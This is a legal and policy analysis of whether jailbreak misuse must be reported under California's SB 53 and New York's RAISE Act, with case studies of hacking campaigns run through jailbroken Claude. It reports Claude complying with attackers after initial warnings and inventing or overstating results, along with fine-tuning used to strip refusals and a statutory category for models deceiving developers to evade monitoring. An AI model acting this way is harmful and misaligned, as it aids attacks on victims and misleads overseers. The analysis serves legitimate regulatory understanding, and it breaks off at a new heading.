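# Whether misuse through a jailbreak is a reportable critical safety incident under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

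## The two laws and the question they leave open

California and New York each have a law requiring developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence models to report "critical safety incidents" to a state office. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws respond to concern about catastrophes such as AI-assisted weapons and large cyberattacks. A jailbreak, in which a user gets a model to do something its developer has tried to make it refuse, could lead to such a catastrophe. Does the developer have to report misuse through a jailbreak?

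Misuse through a jailbreak is sometimes a reportable critical safety incident under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, depending on what the model did after its safeguards failed and what harm followed. The two laws share a definition of a critical safety incident, which mentions neither jailbreaks nor failed safeguards. It covers four kinds of event: injury that follows from theft of a model or tampering with it, harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes, injury from loss of control, and a model's deception of its own developer. A jailbreak that only produces a forbidden answer seems to fall outside this definition, but that is an inference from the text, and no official ruling on a jailbreak appears to be public yet.

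The gap matters because the California Legislature wanted incident reports to "enable monitoring of the post-deployment impacts of artificial intelligence", as it put it in the findings that open *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put the law into practice, likewise describes the law's aim as generating evidence about AI risks for later policy. How often safeguards fail after a model's public release is obvious evidence of this kind, but a developer may never have to report most of those failures.

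### What a jailbreak is, and why some succeed

A model that has only been trained on large amounts of text will help with many tasks, including some dangerous ones. Developers therefore add misuse safeguards, meaning any measures intended to stop harmful use. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests. Classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models, check users' messages or the model's replies and block exchanges that look dangerous. Developers also monitor accounts for patterns of abuse and ban the users they catch, which is a slower process. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to refuse or block.

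A jailbreak fits badly with the parts of the two laws that deal with stolen or altered weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. In a harmless example, a school gives its pupils a mathematics tutor built on a language model and instructs it to offer hints but never the final answer. A pupil who asks for the answer to question seven gets a hint. The pupil then asks for a short story in which a shopkeeper works through the same sum aloud, and the story contains the answer. The pupil got it without stealing a password or changing the code or the model's weights.

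Developers expect some jailbreak attempts to work. A model learns to refuse from examples, but users can phrase a request in more ways than any set of examples covers, and anyone who fails can usually try again. Stricter safeguards also block more legitimate requests. A nursing student and a poisoner may ask the same question about how a toxin acts on the body, so a classifier strict enough to stop every poisoner will also turn away many nursing students.

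Even safeguards that stop nearly every harmful attempt can let many through on a popular model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users make 200,000 harmful attempts in a month and the safeguards stop 99.9% of them. The bypass rate, the share of harmful attempts that get through, is then 0.1%, and 200 attempts succeed. Most of them probably lead to nothing. Separate reports on each would overwhelm a state office, but without any reports the office could not tell whether the bypass rate was rising.

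### Who the laws cover and what else they require

Both laws apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The total includes any later fine-tuning by the developer. Anyone who trains or starts training such a model is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

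Every frontier developer has to report critical safety incidents, but in both states only large ones can be fined for failing to. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that buying an AI application does not by itself make a business a frontier developer. So if someone jailbreaks a model inside another company's product, any duty to report falls on the firm that trained the model, which can report the incident only after learning of it.

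Both laws require more than incident reports. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When a frontier developer of any size releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that includes, among other things, the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. They must regularly send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their own models in-house.

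Both laws address misuse safeguards mainly through the framework, in which the developer must describe how it applies "mitigations", how it judges whether they are adequate before release, and how it uses third parties to test them. Either state's attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own framework. On this reading, a company that promised in its framework to investigate serious jailbreaks and then ignored one could be in violation even if it had no incident to report. Much would depend on how specific the promise was.

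### How New York came to copy California

SB 53 is California's second attempt at a frontier AI law. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Newsom then called for an expert report on frontier AI policy. Wiener's SB 53 builds on that report's recommendations, as the Office of the Governor of California (2025) noted when Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

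An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists amendments to SB 53 that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed certain categories of critical safety incident to those "that actually result in harm". The harm requirement, which keeps many jailbreaks out of the reporting system, was therefore a deliberate change.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with its own definition of the incidents that developers had to disclose. That version, the 2025 RAISE text, also required annual safety reviews and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to Andrews' *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, published by the privacy association IAPP. Technology lobbyists pushed for a bill closer to SB 53, arguing that state laws should be uniform.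 Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* reports that they got many of their changes, while the bill's sponsors won stronger terms on incident reporting.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes a memorandum in which she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The replacement, S 8828, reached the legislature on 6 January 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

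S 8828 repealed the entire 2025 text. The version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* posted online defines a critical safety incident in the same words as California's law, apart from minor punctuation differences. The definition of catastrophic risk, which is part of that definition, also matches. A jailbreak that counts as a critical safety incident in California should therefore count as one in New York, unless the two states interpret the same words differently. The two laws' surrounding provisions are less similar.

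| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Reports go to | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | An office within the Department of Financial Services |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty for a large developer that fails to report | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
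| Yearly summary of incidents begins | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |

Unlike Cal OES under SB 53, the New York office may also write rules to implement the RAISE Act and consider additional reporting requirements that would serve safety and transparency. Under this wording, the office could try to require reports of failed safeguards that hurt nobody, but whether its power extends that far is untested.

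### Where the two laws stand in December 2026

California's reporting portal is open. Cal OES's page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, invites frontier developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents confidentially. The agency must review reports from developers and may review those from the public.

No report made through the portal appears to have become public, but this is weak evidence about how many exist, because SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported. In the best-known official statement on the definition so far, a Cal OES deputy director said at the same hearing that a summer break-in by OpenAI's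 own AI agents at another company "did not meet the threshold" for a report. No user had jailbroken a model in that case, so the remark settles little about misuse.

The first yearly summary from Cal OES will help only somewhat, because it will be anonymous and aggregated. Johnson (2025) pointed out in CalMatters that readers will not learn which models pose the threat.

SB 53 also requires the California Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. This review does not have to cover the definition of "critical safety incident", so a change to that definition would have to start elsewhere. At least one company has asked for the law to go further. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August OpenAI proposed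 an amendment requiring developers to monitor models under training or evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security controls. The proposal addresses what models do before release, so it does not cover a customer who jailbreaks a finished product.

New York is still setting up the office that will receive reports, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that in September Hochul named the office's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the RAISE Act. The registration portal opened on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and large frontier developers have until 1 January to register. A week after the portal opened, the state's attorney general announced a unit for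 AI enforcement. The Department of Financial Services has published a web page with guidance on deadlines and filings, but no formal regulation under the act seems to have appeared, so companies are preparing for the January start with only that page and the statute.

### The federal position

No federal measure has displaced either law, despite several attempts to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force has to win in court.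 By June 2026 it had joined a suit by the AI company xAI, according to Clubic's *L'IA provoque un bras de fer inédit entre Washington et les États*, but that suit challenges a Colorado law.

Change is more likely to come from Congress. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Its definition of catastrophic risk was close to California's (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in several areas, including incident reporting.

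On 19 November Trahan published an outline that turns this clause into a floor, so that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. The full text was still unpublished at the end of the month. By then Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) judged in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the shape of any federal AI policy was still unclear. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the new members take their seats in January.

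Each state's office may also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer could then follow the federal standard instead, but would still have to send New York a copy of every incident report it files with the federal government.

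## The legal definition applied to a jailbreak

California's definition of a critical safety incident is in section 22757.11 of its Business and Professions Code, and New York's is in section 1420 of its General Business Law. Both have the same four categories, and an event that fits any one of them is reportable:

1. Someone accesses, changes or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorization, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
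2. Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes a death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test meant to provoke it, and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

Category 2 uses the defined term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also engage in one of three listed kinds of conduct: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes with no meaningful human oversight; or evading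 the control of its developer or user.

Both laws exclude risks from information that is already public in a similar form and risks from lawful federal activity. They also exclude harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

### Why category 2 covers most misuse

Category 1 concerns the model's weights, so it does not cover a user who only sends prompts. Category 3 is a poor fit because the user has not lost control of the model, which is doing what the user wants. Category 4 concerns a model that deceives its developer, not a user who tricks a model.

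Category 2 fits misuse better. At least one kind of listed conduct, "expert-level assistance" with a weapon, assumes a human wrongdoer who receives it. The risk can also come from a developer's deployment of a model. Both laws define deployment as making the model available to third parties, who usually include the jailbreaker. In SB 53's opening findings, the California Legislature named "malicious uses" alongside malfunctions as a source of catastrophic risk, with hacking and biological attacks among its examples. The matching finding in New York State Senate's *S. 8828* lacks those words, but this probably has little effect because the definition itself is the same.

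Short summaries of SB 53 can mislead on this point. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* lists "deliberate evasion of safeguards" among the reportable incidents. This seems to paraphrase category 4, in which the model itself evades the safeguards, though it sounds like a jailbreak. The law firm ZwillGen describes a critical safety incident as model behavior that "results in or materially risks" death or serious injury. That description would make a jailbreak that nearly killed someone reportable, but the statute has no general category for near misses.

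### Questions for a misuse case

The definition is easier to apply as a series of yes-or-no questions. Their order is inferred from the text of the two laws, since neither state has published such a test.

| | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did the event involve a frontier model? | Go to 2 | No duty to report |
| 2 | Did someone access, change or copy the weights without authorization, and did a death or bodily injury result? | Report under category 1 | Go to 3 |
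| 3 | Did the model engage in listed conduct? | Go to 4 | Go to 8 |
| 4 | Does an exclusion, such as the one for public information, cover the whole risk? | Go to 8 | Go to 5 |
| 5 | Could the event foreseeably have killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, or done more than $1 billion in property damage? | Go to 6 | Go to 8 |
| 6 | Did it actually do so? | Report under category 2 | Go to 7 |
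| 7 | Did it cause any smaller harm? | Report on a broad reading of category 2; on a strict reading, go to 8 | Go to 8 |
| 8 | Did loss of control cause a death or bodily injury, or did the model deceive its developer in the way category 4 describes? | Report under category 3 or 4 | No duty to report |

Question 3 rules out most jailbreaks. Suppose a user jailbreaks a frontier model to get a guide to picking locks, and a burglar uses it to burgle a house. The safeguards failed and somebody suffered a loss, but the developer has nothing to report because the burglar, not the model, committed the theft.

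If the answer to question 1 is no, the developer has no duty to report, but SB 53 still encourages developers to report critical safety incidents that involve foundation models below the computing threshold.

### How much harm category 2 requires

Question 7 has two possible answers because nobody has settled what "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" means. On a strict reading, more than 50 people must be killed or seriously injured, or property damage must exceed $1 billion. On a broad reading, any harm is enough once a risk of that size has begun to materialize.

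In a hypothetical case, a criminal jailbreaks a model and leaves it to attack a chemical plant's control system on its own. The attack releases a toxic cloud that could have killed hundreds of people in the nearest town, but the wind blows it out to sea and it burns only three workers. The developer has to report the attack only under the broad reading.

On the strict reading, which follows the ordinary meaning of the words, a risk materializes when the feared event happens. Both laws define a catastrophic risk by its size, and burns to three workers are too small to meet that definition. The drafters also knew how to set a lower bar, because categories 1 and 3 require only "death or bodily injury", but in category 2 they used a term defined by large numbers.

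Supporters of the broad reading can point to the word "harm", which has no numerical threshold. If the drafters had meant only completed disasters, they could have written just "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Courts generally avoid readings that make part of a statute redundant, and the words "harm resulting from" add something only if a risk can materialize before the full harm has occurred. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because statutes often contain redundant words.

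The neighboring categories also make the strict reading look odd. If the criminal had stolen the model's weights instead of jailbreaking it, burns to a single worker would have made the attack reportable. It is hard to see why the state would require a report for one injured worker after a theft but not for three after a jailbreak. One possible reason is that a stolen model is more alarming in itself, because the thief can keep using it without any safeguards.

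Section 5(b) of SB 53 also requires courts to construe the act liberally "to effectuate its purposes". According to the findings, one of those purposes is to keep public authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". A report that arrives after 50 deaths does little to serve that purpose, because the authorities will probably already know about the deaths. But the text must still support a liberal reading, and section 5(b) does not remove the numerical thresholds from the definition of catastrophic risk.

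S 8828 has a similar finding about emerging risks but no clause on liberal construction, which is one reason the same words could end up with different meanings in the two states.

The broad reading also needs a limit, or it would cover petty crime. Theft without human oversight is listed conduct, so a model that runs a $40 scam on its own has engaged in it. If the catastrophic risk is the general possibility that a frontier model might one day steal a billion dollars, every such scam is harm from that risk. A more sensible version would cover only events that could foreseeably have reached the threshold. This would exclude the scam but not the attack on the chemical plant. Question 5 in the table includes this limit.

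### What the drafting history adds

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published two analyses titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), one before and one after the bill's main amendments. The first, prepared for a hearing on 16 July, sets out the earlier definitions. The second, for a hearing on 11 September, sets out the definitions that became law.

| | July 2025 bill | Signed law |
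|---|---|---|
| Category 1: weights | Any unauthorized access, change or copying | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| Category 2: catastrophic harm | Harm from the materialization of a catastrophic risk | Unchanged |
| Category 3: loss of control | Death, bodily injury or property damage | Death or bodily injury |
| Category 4: deception | Any deception of the developer to subvert its controls, outside a test | Only if it also shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
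| Casualties for a catastrophic risk | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Source of the harm | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts one or assists in one | The model conducts one with no meaningful human oversight |

The last two rows matter most for misuse. Under the July bill, a jailbroken model could have created a catastrophic risk by writing attack code for a human hacker, and the damage could have built up over a long campaign. Under the signed law, the risk counts only if the model carries out the attack more or less by itself and the damage comes from one incident. Lowering the casualty figure from 100 to 50 widened the law, but probably not enough to offset these two requirements.

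In September, the committee remarked that amendments had narrowed certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". The table shows that this remark fits category 1, which had no harm requirement in July, but not category 2, which had always required harm. An ordinary jailbreak that hurt nobody would therefore have fallen outside category 2 even under the July bill. The remark may slightly favor the broad reading, because the committee used "harm" for a category in which one injury is enough.

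The September analysis supports the broad reading more directly where it describes the purpose of incident reporting. The committee wanted a system that would identify potential harms and deal with them "before escalating into catastrophes". That system cannot work if developers have to report only after a catastrophe.

Both laws set a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In both analyses, the committee illustrated this deadline with a developer that detects that its model "helped develop a bioweapon". That example may fall outside category 2 on any reading, because the category requires harm and a weapon that nobody has used may not have harmed anyone.

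The example probably shows what the committee's staff assumed rather than what the statutory text covers. It first appeared in July, and staff repeated it almost unchanged in September. California courts can consult committee analyses when a statute is ambiguous, but the requirement of some harm is unambiguous.

### How others have read category 2

The clearest published reading is strict. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an Institute for Law & AI commentary, Arnold and Llerena (2026) observe that three of the four categories require actual harm, ranging from a single bodily injury to the full 50 casualties or $1 billion. They note that a third state law, Illinois's SB 315, has the same definition. They call the bar "exceptionally high" and argue that if only disasters are reportable, governments will learn little they do not already know. But they do not discuss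 the wording of category 2 or consider the alternative reading, because the case that interested them depended on category 4.

Other summaries help less. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, an online commentary, lists "a materialization of catastrophic risks" as a reportable event, without the separate word "harm" on which the broad reading relies. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) keeps "harm" but drops "materialization". Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) repeats the statutory phrase. These lawyers and commentators were describing the law in passing, not trying to resolve the ambiguity, so their different wordings are weak evidence of disagreement.

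No official interpretation of the phrase appears to be public. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page refers readers to the full text of the bill. The Cal OES deputy director said the break-in by OpenAI's agents fell below the threshold, and may have been using the strict reading. But the remark also fits the broad reading if the agency thought the break-in never threatened catastrophic damage.

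The two states would probably settle the question in different ways. The New York office could use its rulemaking power to define "materialization." Cal OES has no comparable power, so a binding answer in California would have to come from the Legislature or from a court, most likely in a suit by the attorney general against a large developer for failing to report an incident.

Until then, the strict reading seems more natural, though the broad reading seems to fit better with what the Legislature wanted. A developer that did not report the three burned workers would have a respectable defense, but a large developer would risk a penalty. Filing a report would take little work. The form requires a date, a short description, a note on whether the incident involved internal use of the model, and the reasons the incident qualifies. Having to give reasons may deter some companies, because a developer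 that reported the three workers would have to adopt the broad reading in writing.

### Safeguards removed by changing the weights

Some people get past a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The right examples can undo refusal training. Fine-tuning changes how the model turns inputs into outputs, so category 1 may apply to it even though it would not apply to a prompt.

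Category 1 is in some respects much wider than category 2, because it has no list of conduct, no exclusion for public information and no minimum number of victims. If someone steals a model, strips out its safeguards and uses its advice to poison one person, the theft is reportable even if the same advice is available in any library. However, the injury must result from someone accessing, changing or copying the weights, and that act must be "unauthorized". Neither law defines that word or specifies whose authorization counts.

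Stolen weights are the easiest case because the thief had no permission to access or copy them, and nobody gave permission for the later fine-tuning. Under category 1, the developer has to report the theft if the stolen model then contributes to injuring someone, but not otherwise, however dangerous the model is. The July 2025 bill would have required a report even without an injury.

The definition is harder to apply when a developer publishes a model's weights so that anyone can download and adapt the model. Both laws define deployment to include making a model available for "modification" and "copying", which covers this practice. A person who downloads such a model and fine-tunes it to remove its refusals has generally done something the developer allowed, so category 1 would not apply.

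The answer could change if the license forbids removing safeguards. A developer could argue that it authorized people to modify the weights and that a breach of the license is a separate matter between it and the user. A regulator could reply that the developer never authorized this modification. The text supports both arguments. Section 5(b) gives the regulator's argument some support in California, but treating every license breach as unauthorized modification would make the scope of a public reporting duty depend on each company's contract terms.

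Before SB 53 passed, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations raised a related problem. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced in September, they asked for a clause relieving the original developer of any obligations for models that outsiders had "substantially modified". The signed law has no such clause, so a developer cannot assume that its duty ends once someone else has altered the model. The omission is weak evidence of what legislators thought, however, because the definitions were already final when the committee met.

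If the original developer does not report a modified model, probably nobody else will have to. A person who fine-tunes a model with modest computing power has not done enough training to become a frontier developer. Yet the original developer may never hear what happened. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged in July that developers of open-weight models do not control them after release and cannot shut them down. A developer that cannot see how people use its model will learn of an injury mainly from the police or the press.

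In a fine-tuning service, the customer sends in examples, the developer trains the model on its own computers, and the customer uses the resulting model without ever holding its weights. Suppose a customer disguises harmful examples as harmless ones and gets a model that no longer refuses harmful requests. The developer modified the model itself, which suggests that it authorized the change. But it agreed to train on permitted material, and the customer obtained the change by deceit.

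The second view seems more persuasive if the developer's terms clearly banned such training, because permission obtained by lying about the material does not cover the training that actually took place, though a developer could still dispute this. Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones. A developer would have only a weak argument that this does not modify the model's weights, because both laws define a model weight by its role in turning inputs into outputs, and the added numbers have that role in the new model.

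Using stolen passwords and access keys usually falls outside category 1. A person who logs in to someone else's account and sends prompts has used the model without authorization but has not gained access to its weights. If running a prompt through the weights counted as access to them, every customer would have access, and the laws' separate references to use, modification and copying would make little sense. The outcome would be different if the stolen password belonged to an engineer and opened the system where the developer stores the weights.

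SB 53's whistleblower chapter has a wider version of category 1. Section 1107 of the Labor Code covers tampering with or theft of weights that leads to death, injury, or "damage to, or loss of, property", and it applies to all foundation models, not only frontier models. FindLaw's copy of the code has the same wording. If a thief used a stolen model to wipe a company's records and hurt nobody, the event would be a critical safety incident under the whistleblower chapter but not under category 1 of the reporting chapter.

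This difference has little practical effect. The whistleblower chapter protects employees whose jobs involve the risk of critical safety incidents, so its wider definition mainly affects which employees are covered and does not expand what the developer must report. If anything, the difference makes it harder to argue that property damage belongs in category 1 of the reporting duty, since the Legislature included property damage in the whistleblower chapter and left it out of the reporting chapter. S 8828 has no whistleblower chapter.

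### Whether it matters that the user broke the rules

Neither law makes an exception for incidents in which the user broke the terms of service and defeated the developer's safeguards. A frontier developer must report "any critical safety incident" that pertains to its models, and the definition depends on what happened rather than on who was to blame. Bypassing safeguards is therefore not reportable unless a reportable harm or deception follows, and a disaster that the model helps cause is reportable even if the model never refused the user's requests.

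A jailbreak could still matter indirectly, because a catastrophic risk has to be "foreseeable and material". A developer might argue that its safeguards had made the risk immaterial, or that nobody could have foreseen the technique that bypassed them. Either argument would be difficult to make after a disaster. A large developer that had identified a dangerous capability in its published risk summary could hardly claim later that misuse of it was unforeseeable, even if the particular jailbreak was new.

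Under section 1427(3) of New York's RAISE Act, nothing in the act prevents a large frontier developer from asserting that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm from a critical safety incident. A developer could use this provision in court to blame the person who jailbroke the model. The provision concerns responsibility for the harm, while the duty to report is in a different section with no such qualification. The provision's wording also implies that an event can be a critical safety incident even when someone other than the developer caused the damage. SB 53 has no equivalent provision, but nothing in it stops a developer from making the same argument after filing its report.

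## Hacking campaigns run through a jailbroken Claude

Since 2025, several groups of hackers have got past the safeguards on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and used it to break into businesses and government agencies. Two of the conditions for a cyberattack to fall under category 2 are that the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and that the attack threatens harm on a catastrophic scale. None of the best-documented campaigns clearly meets both conditions, though one from 2026 comes fairly close.

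These campaigns may also not have involved a frontier model. Anthropic's threat reports do not give the computing power used to train the models, and the smaller Claude models may fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Anthropic had no duty to report any misuse of a model below that threshold.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign by what it believes is a Chinese state-sponsored group. It calls the group GTG-1002, where GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, the company's label for people who misuse AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

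The group used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run commands on a computer. After getting past Claude's refusal training, the hackers had it look for weak points in the targets' networks, write code to exploit them, test stolen passwords and sort through the data it copied. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of this tactical work on its own.

The operators kept four decisions for themselves. They picked the targets, approved the move from studying a network to attacking it, authorized using stolen passwords to reach further systems, and decided which data to take. These decisions took little time. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In its example of a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes.

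Refusal training failed to stop the attack, but the attack went on long enough for monitoring to detect it. Anthropic then spent ten days working out its extent. The company banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations and shared information with the authorities, although neither California nor New York yet had a law in force that required a report.

The 80% to 90% figure warrants caution. Anthropic is its only source, and the company named no victims and published no technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other investigators could check. Its main evidence of autonomy is that the campaign at its peak sent thousands of requests, several per second, faster than anyone could type. That speed shows that software was sending the requests, but not how closely anyone was watching. Anthropic could also see only what the hackers did with Claude,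 so its estimate may leave out planning and checking they did elsewhere.

Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. The hackers therefore had to check its claims, which the company regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Whether occasional approval counts as oversight

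SB 53 does not define "meaningful", and Anthropic's descriptions of GTG-1002 support arguments both for and against meaningful human involvement. The company describes a cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale", but one of its headings refers to "human supervision". Anthropic was not making a legal judgment in either place.

The human who oversees the model can apparently be the criminal, because the definition requires only that the oversight be human and meaningful. A hacker who watches a jailbroken model closely therefore makes the attack less likely to be reportable. This sounds perverse, but it fits the change legislators made in 2025, when they removed attacks in which a model merely assists a human hacker. Someone could argue that "oversight" means only oversight by a person trying to prevent harm, but then nearly every attack through a jailbreak would lack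 it, and the change would have achieved very little.

The amount of supervision needed is less clear. If a building contractor visits a site for ten minutes at each stage, and the crew can't go on without his signature, most people would say that he supervises the job, even though he lays no bricks. GTG-1002's operators had a similar role. They could have stopped the attack at each approval, and Claude gave them its written findings before they authorized the exploitation.

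But the word "meaningful" must exclude some supervision, such as approving work without checking it. An operator who spends two minutes on four hours of work done at machine speed cannot have checked much of it. Between approvals, Claude also chose which systems to search and which passwords to try.

One difficulty is that "conduct" could mean the whole campaign, which people supervised, or its individual steps, some of which ran for hours without anyone intervening. Reading it as the whole campaign seems better, because almost any automated tool runs unattended for a while, and looking at individual steps would exclude very few AI-assisted attacks. A California regulator could still defend the step-by-step reading by citing the act's instruction to construe it liberally.

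A workable test might be whether a person understood what the model was about to do before the harmful step and could have stopped it. Neither law contains this test, but it would help define "meaningful" without requiring someone to watch constantly. GTG-1002's approvals would probably pass, because the operators saw Claude's findings before they let it attack and made the final choice of data.

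Another kind of listed conduct, a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", would let a regulator avoid the oversight question, but it fits this campaign poorly. The phrase describes something the model does, and here the hackers evaded the controls while Claude followed their instructions. A jailbroken model is in some sense outside its developer's control, but if every jailbreak counted as evasion by the model, the separate limits on weapons help and unsupervised crime would have almost no effect.

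GTG-1002 came before either law took effect. Even if the laws had applied, Anthropic would probably not have had to report it, because people approved the main steps and no known death, injury or loss came near the thresholds. Category 4 does not fit either, because Claude gave its false results to the hackers and nothing suggests that it deceived Anthropic. Anthropic would have had to report the campaign if Claude had set off a chemical release at one of the manufacturers, without any operator ordering or expecting it, and the release had killed more than 50 people.

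An extortion campaign from earlier in 2025 is an easier case. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes it as a large-scale operation that used Claude Code, and it hit 17 organizations. In its later account of GTG-1002, Anthropic wrote that people in the extortion campaign were "very much in the loop", so the question of how many human approvals are enough doesn't arise. Even if all 17 attacks counted as one incident, losses would have had to average almost $59 million per victim to reach $1 billion. This verdict is also hypothetical, but again there would have been nothing to report unless the attack had run unattended and caused losses on that scale.

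### The theft of Mexican government records

The theft of Mexican government data is a real test of SB 53 because it continued after the law took effect. It began in December 2025, and Gambit Security, an Israeli cybersecurity startup, disclosed it in late February 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), an unknown Claude user attacked several government agencies and took a huge amount of tax and voter information.

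VentureBeat reported that Gambit found the breach while testing new ways to hunt for intruders. Researchers quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* said Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts.

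Published accounts differ on the number of victims and attackers. Paganini's *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* (March 2026) counted ten agencies and a financial institution as victims. Gambit published a fuller technical report on 10 April, and later accounts mostly refer to nine agencies. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* attributes the attack to a small group, while Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026) refers to one person.

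The early accounts also describe about a month of activity, while the later ones date it from late December to mid-February. Both may be right, because Paganini says the attackers used Claude for about a month, and the whole campaign may have lasted longer.

The accounts agree more closely on how much data the attackers took: about 150 gigabytes, including some 195 million tax records. Mexico has roughly 130 million people, so the total must include companies, duplicates or people who have died. Live Science also reports 15.5 million vehicle registration records.

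A person seems to have directed much of the work. Paganini reports more than 1,000 prompts to Claude Code, or more than 30 a day over a month. Those prompts led to thousands of commands, which suggests only a few per prompt on average, though some prompts may have started long stretches of unattended work. Expert Insights describes a mix of manual techniques and AI-assisted automation. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, has tracked apparently related activity and describes a more modest role for the models, with the attackers using them to troubleshoot problems.

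On this evidence, the hacker supervised Claude more closely than GTG-1002's operators did, and the theft was probably not listed conduct. But it is easy to imagine Claude carrying out the same theft unattended, and whether that would be reportable depends on the $1 billion threshold.

### Whether copied data is damaged or lost property

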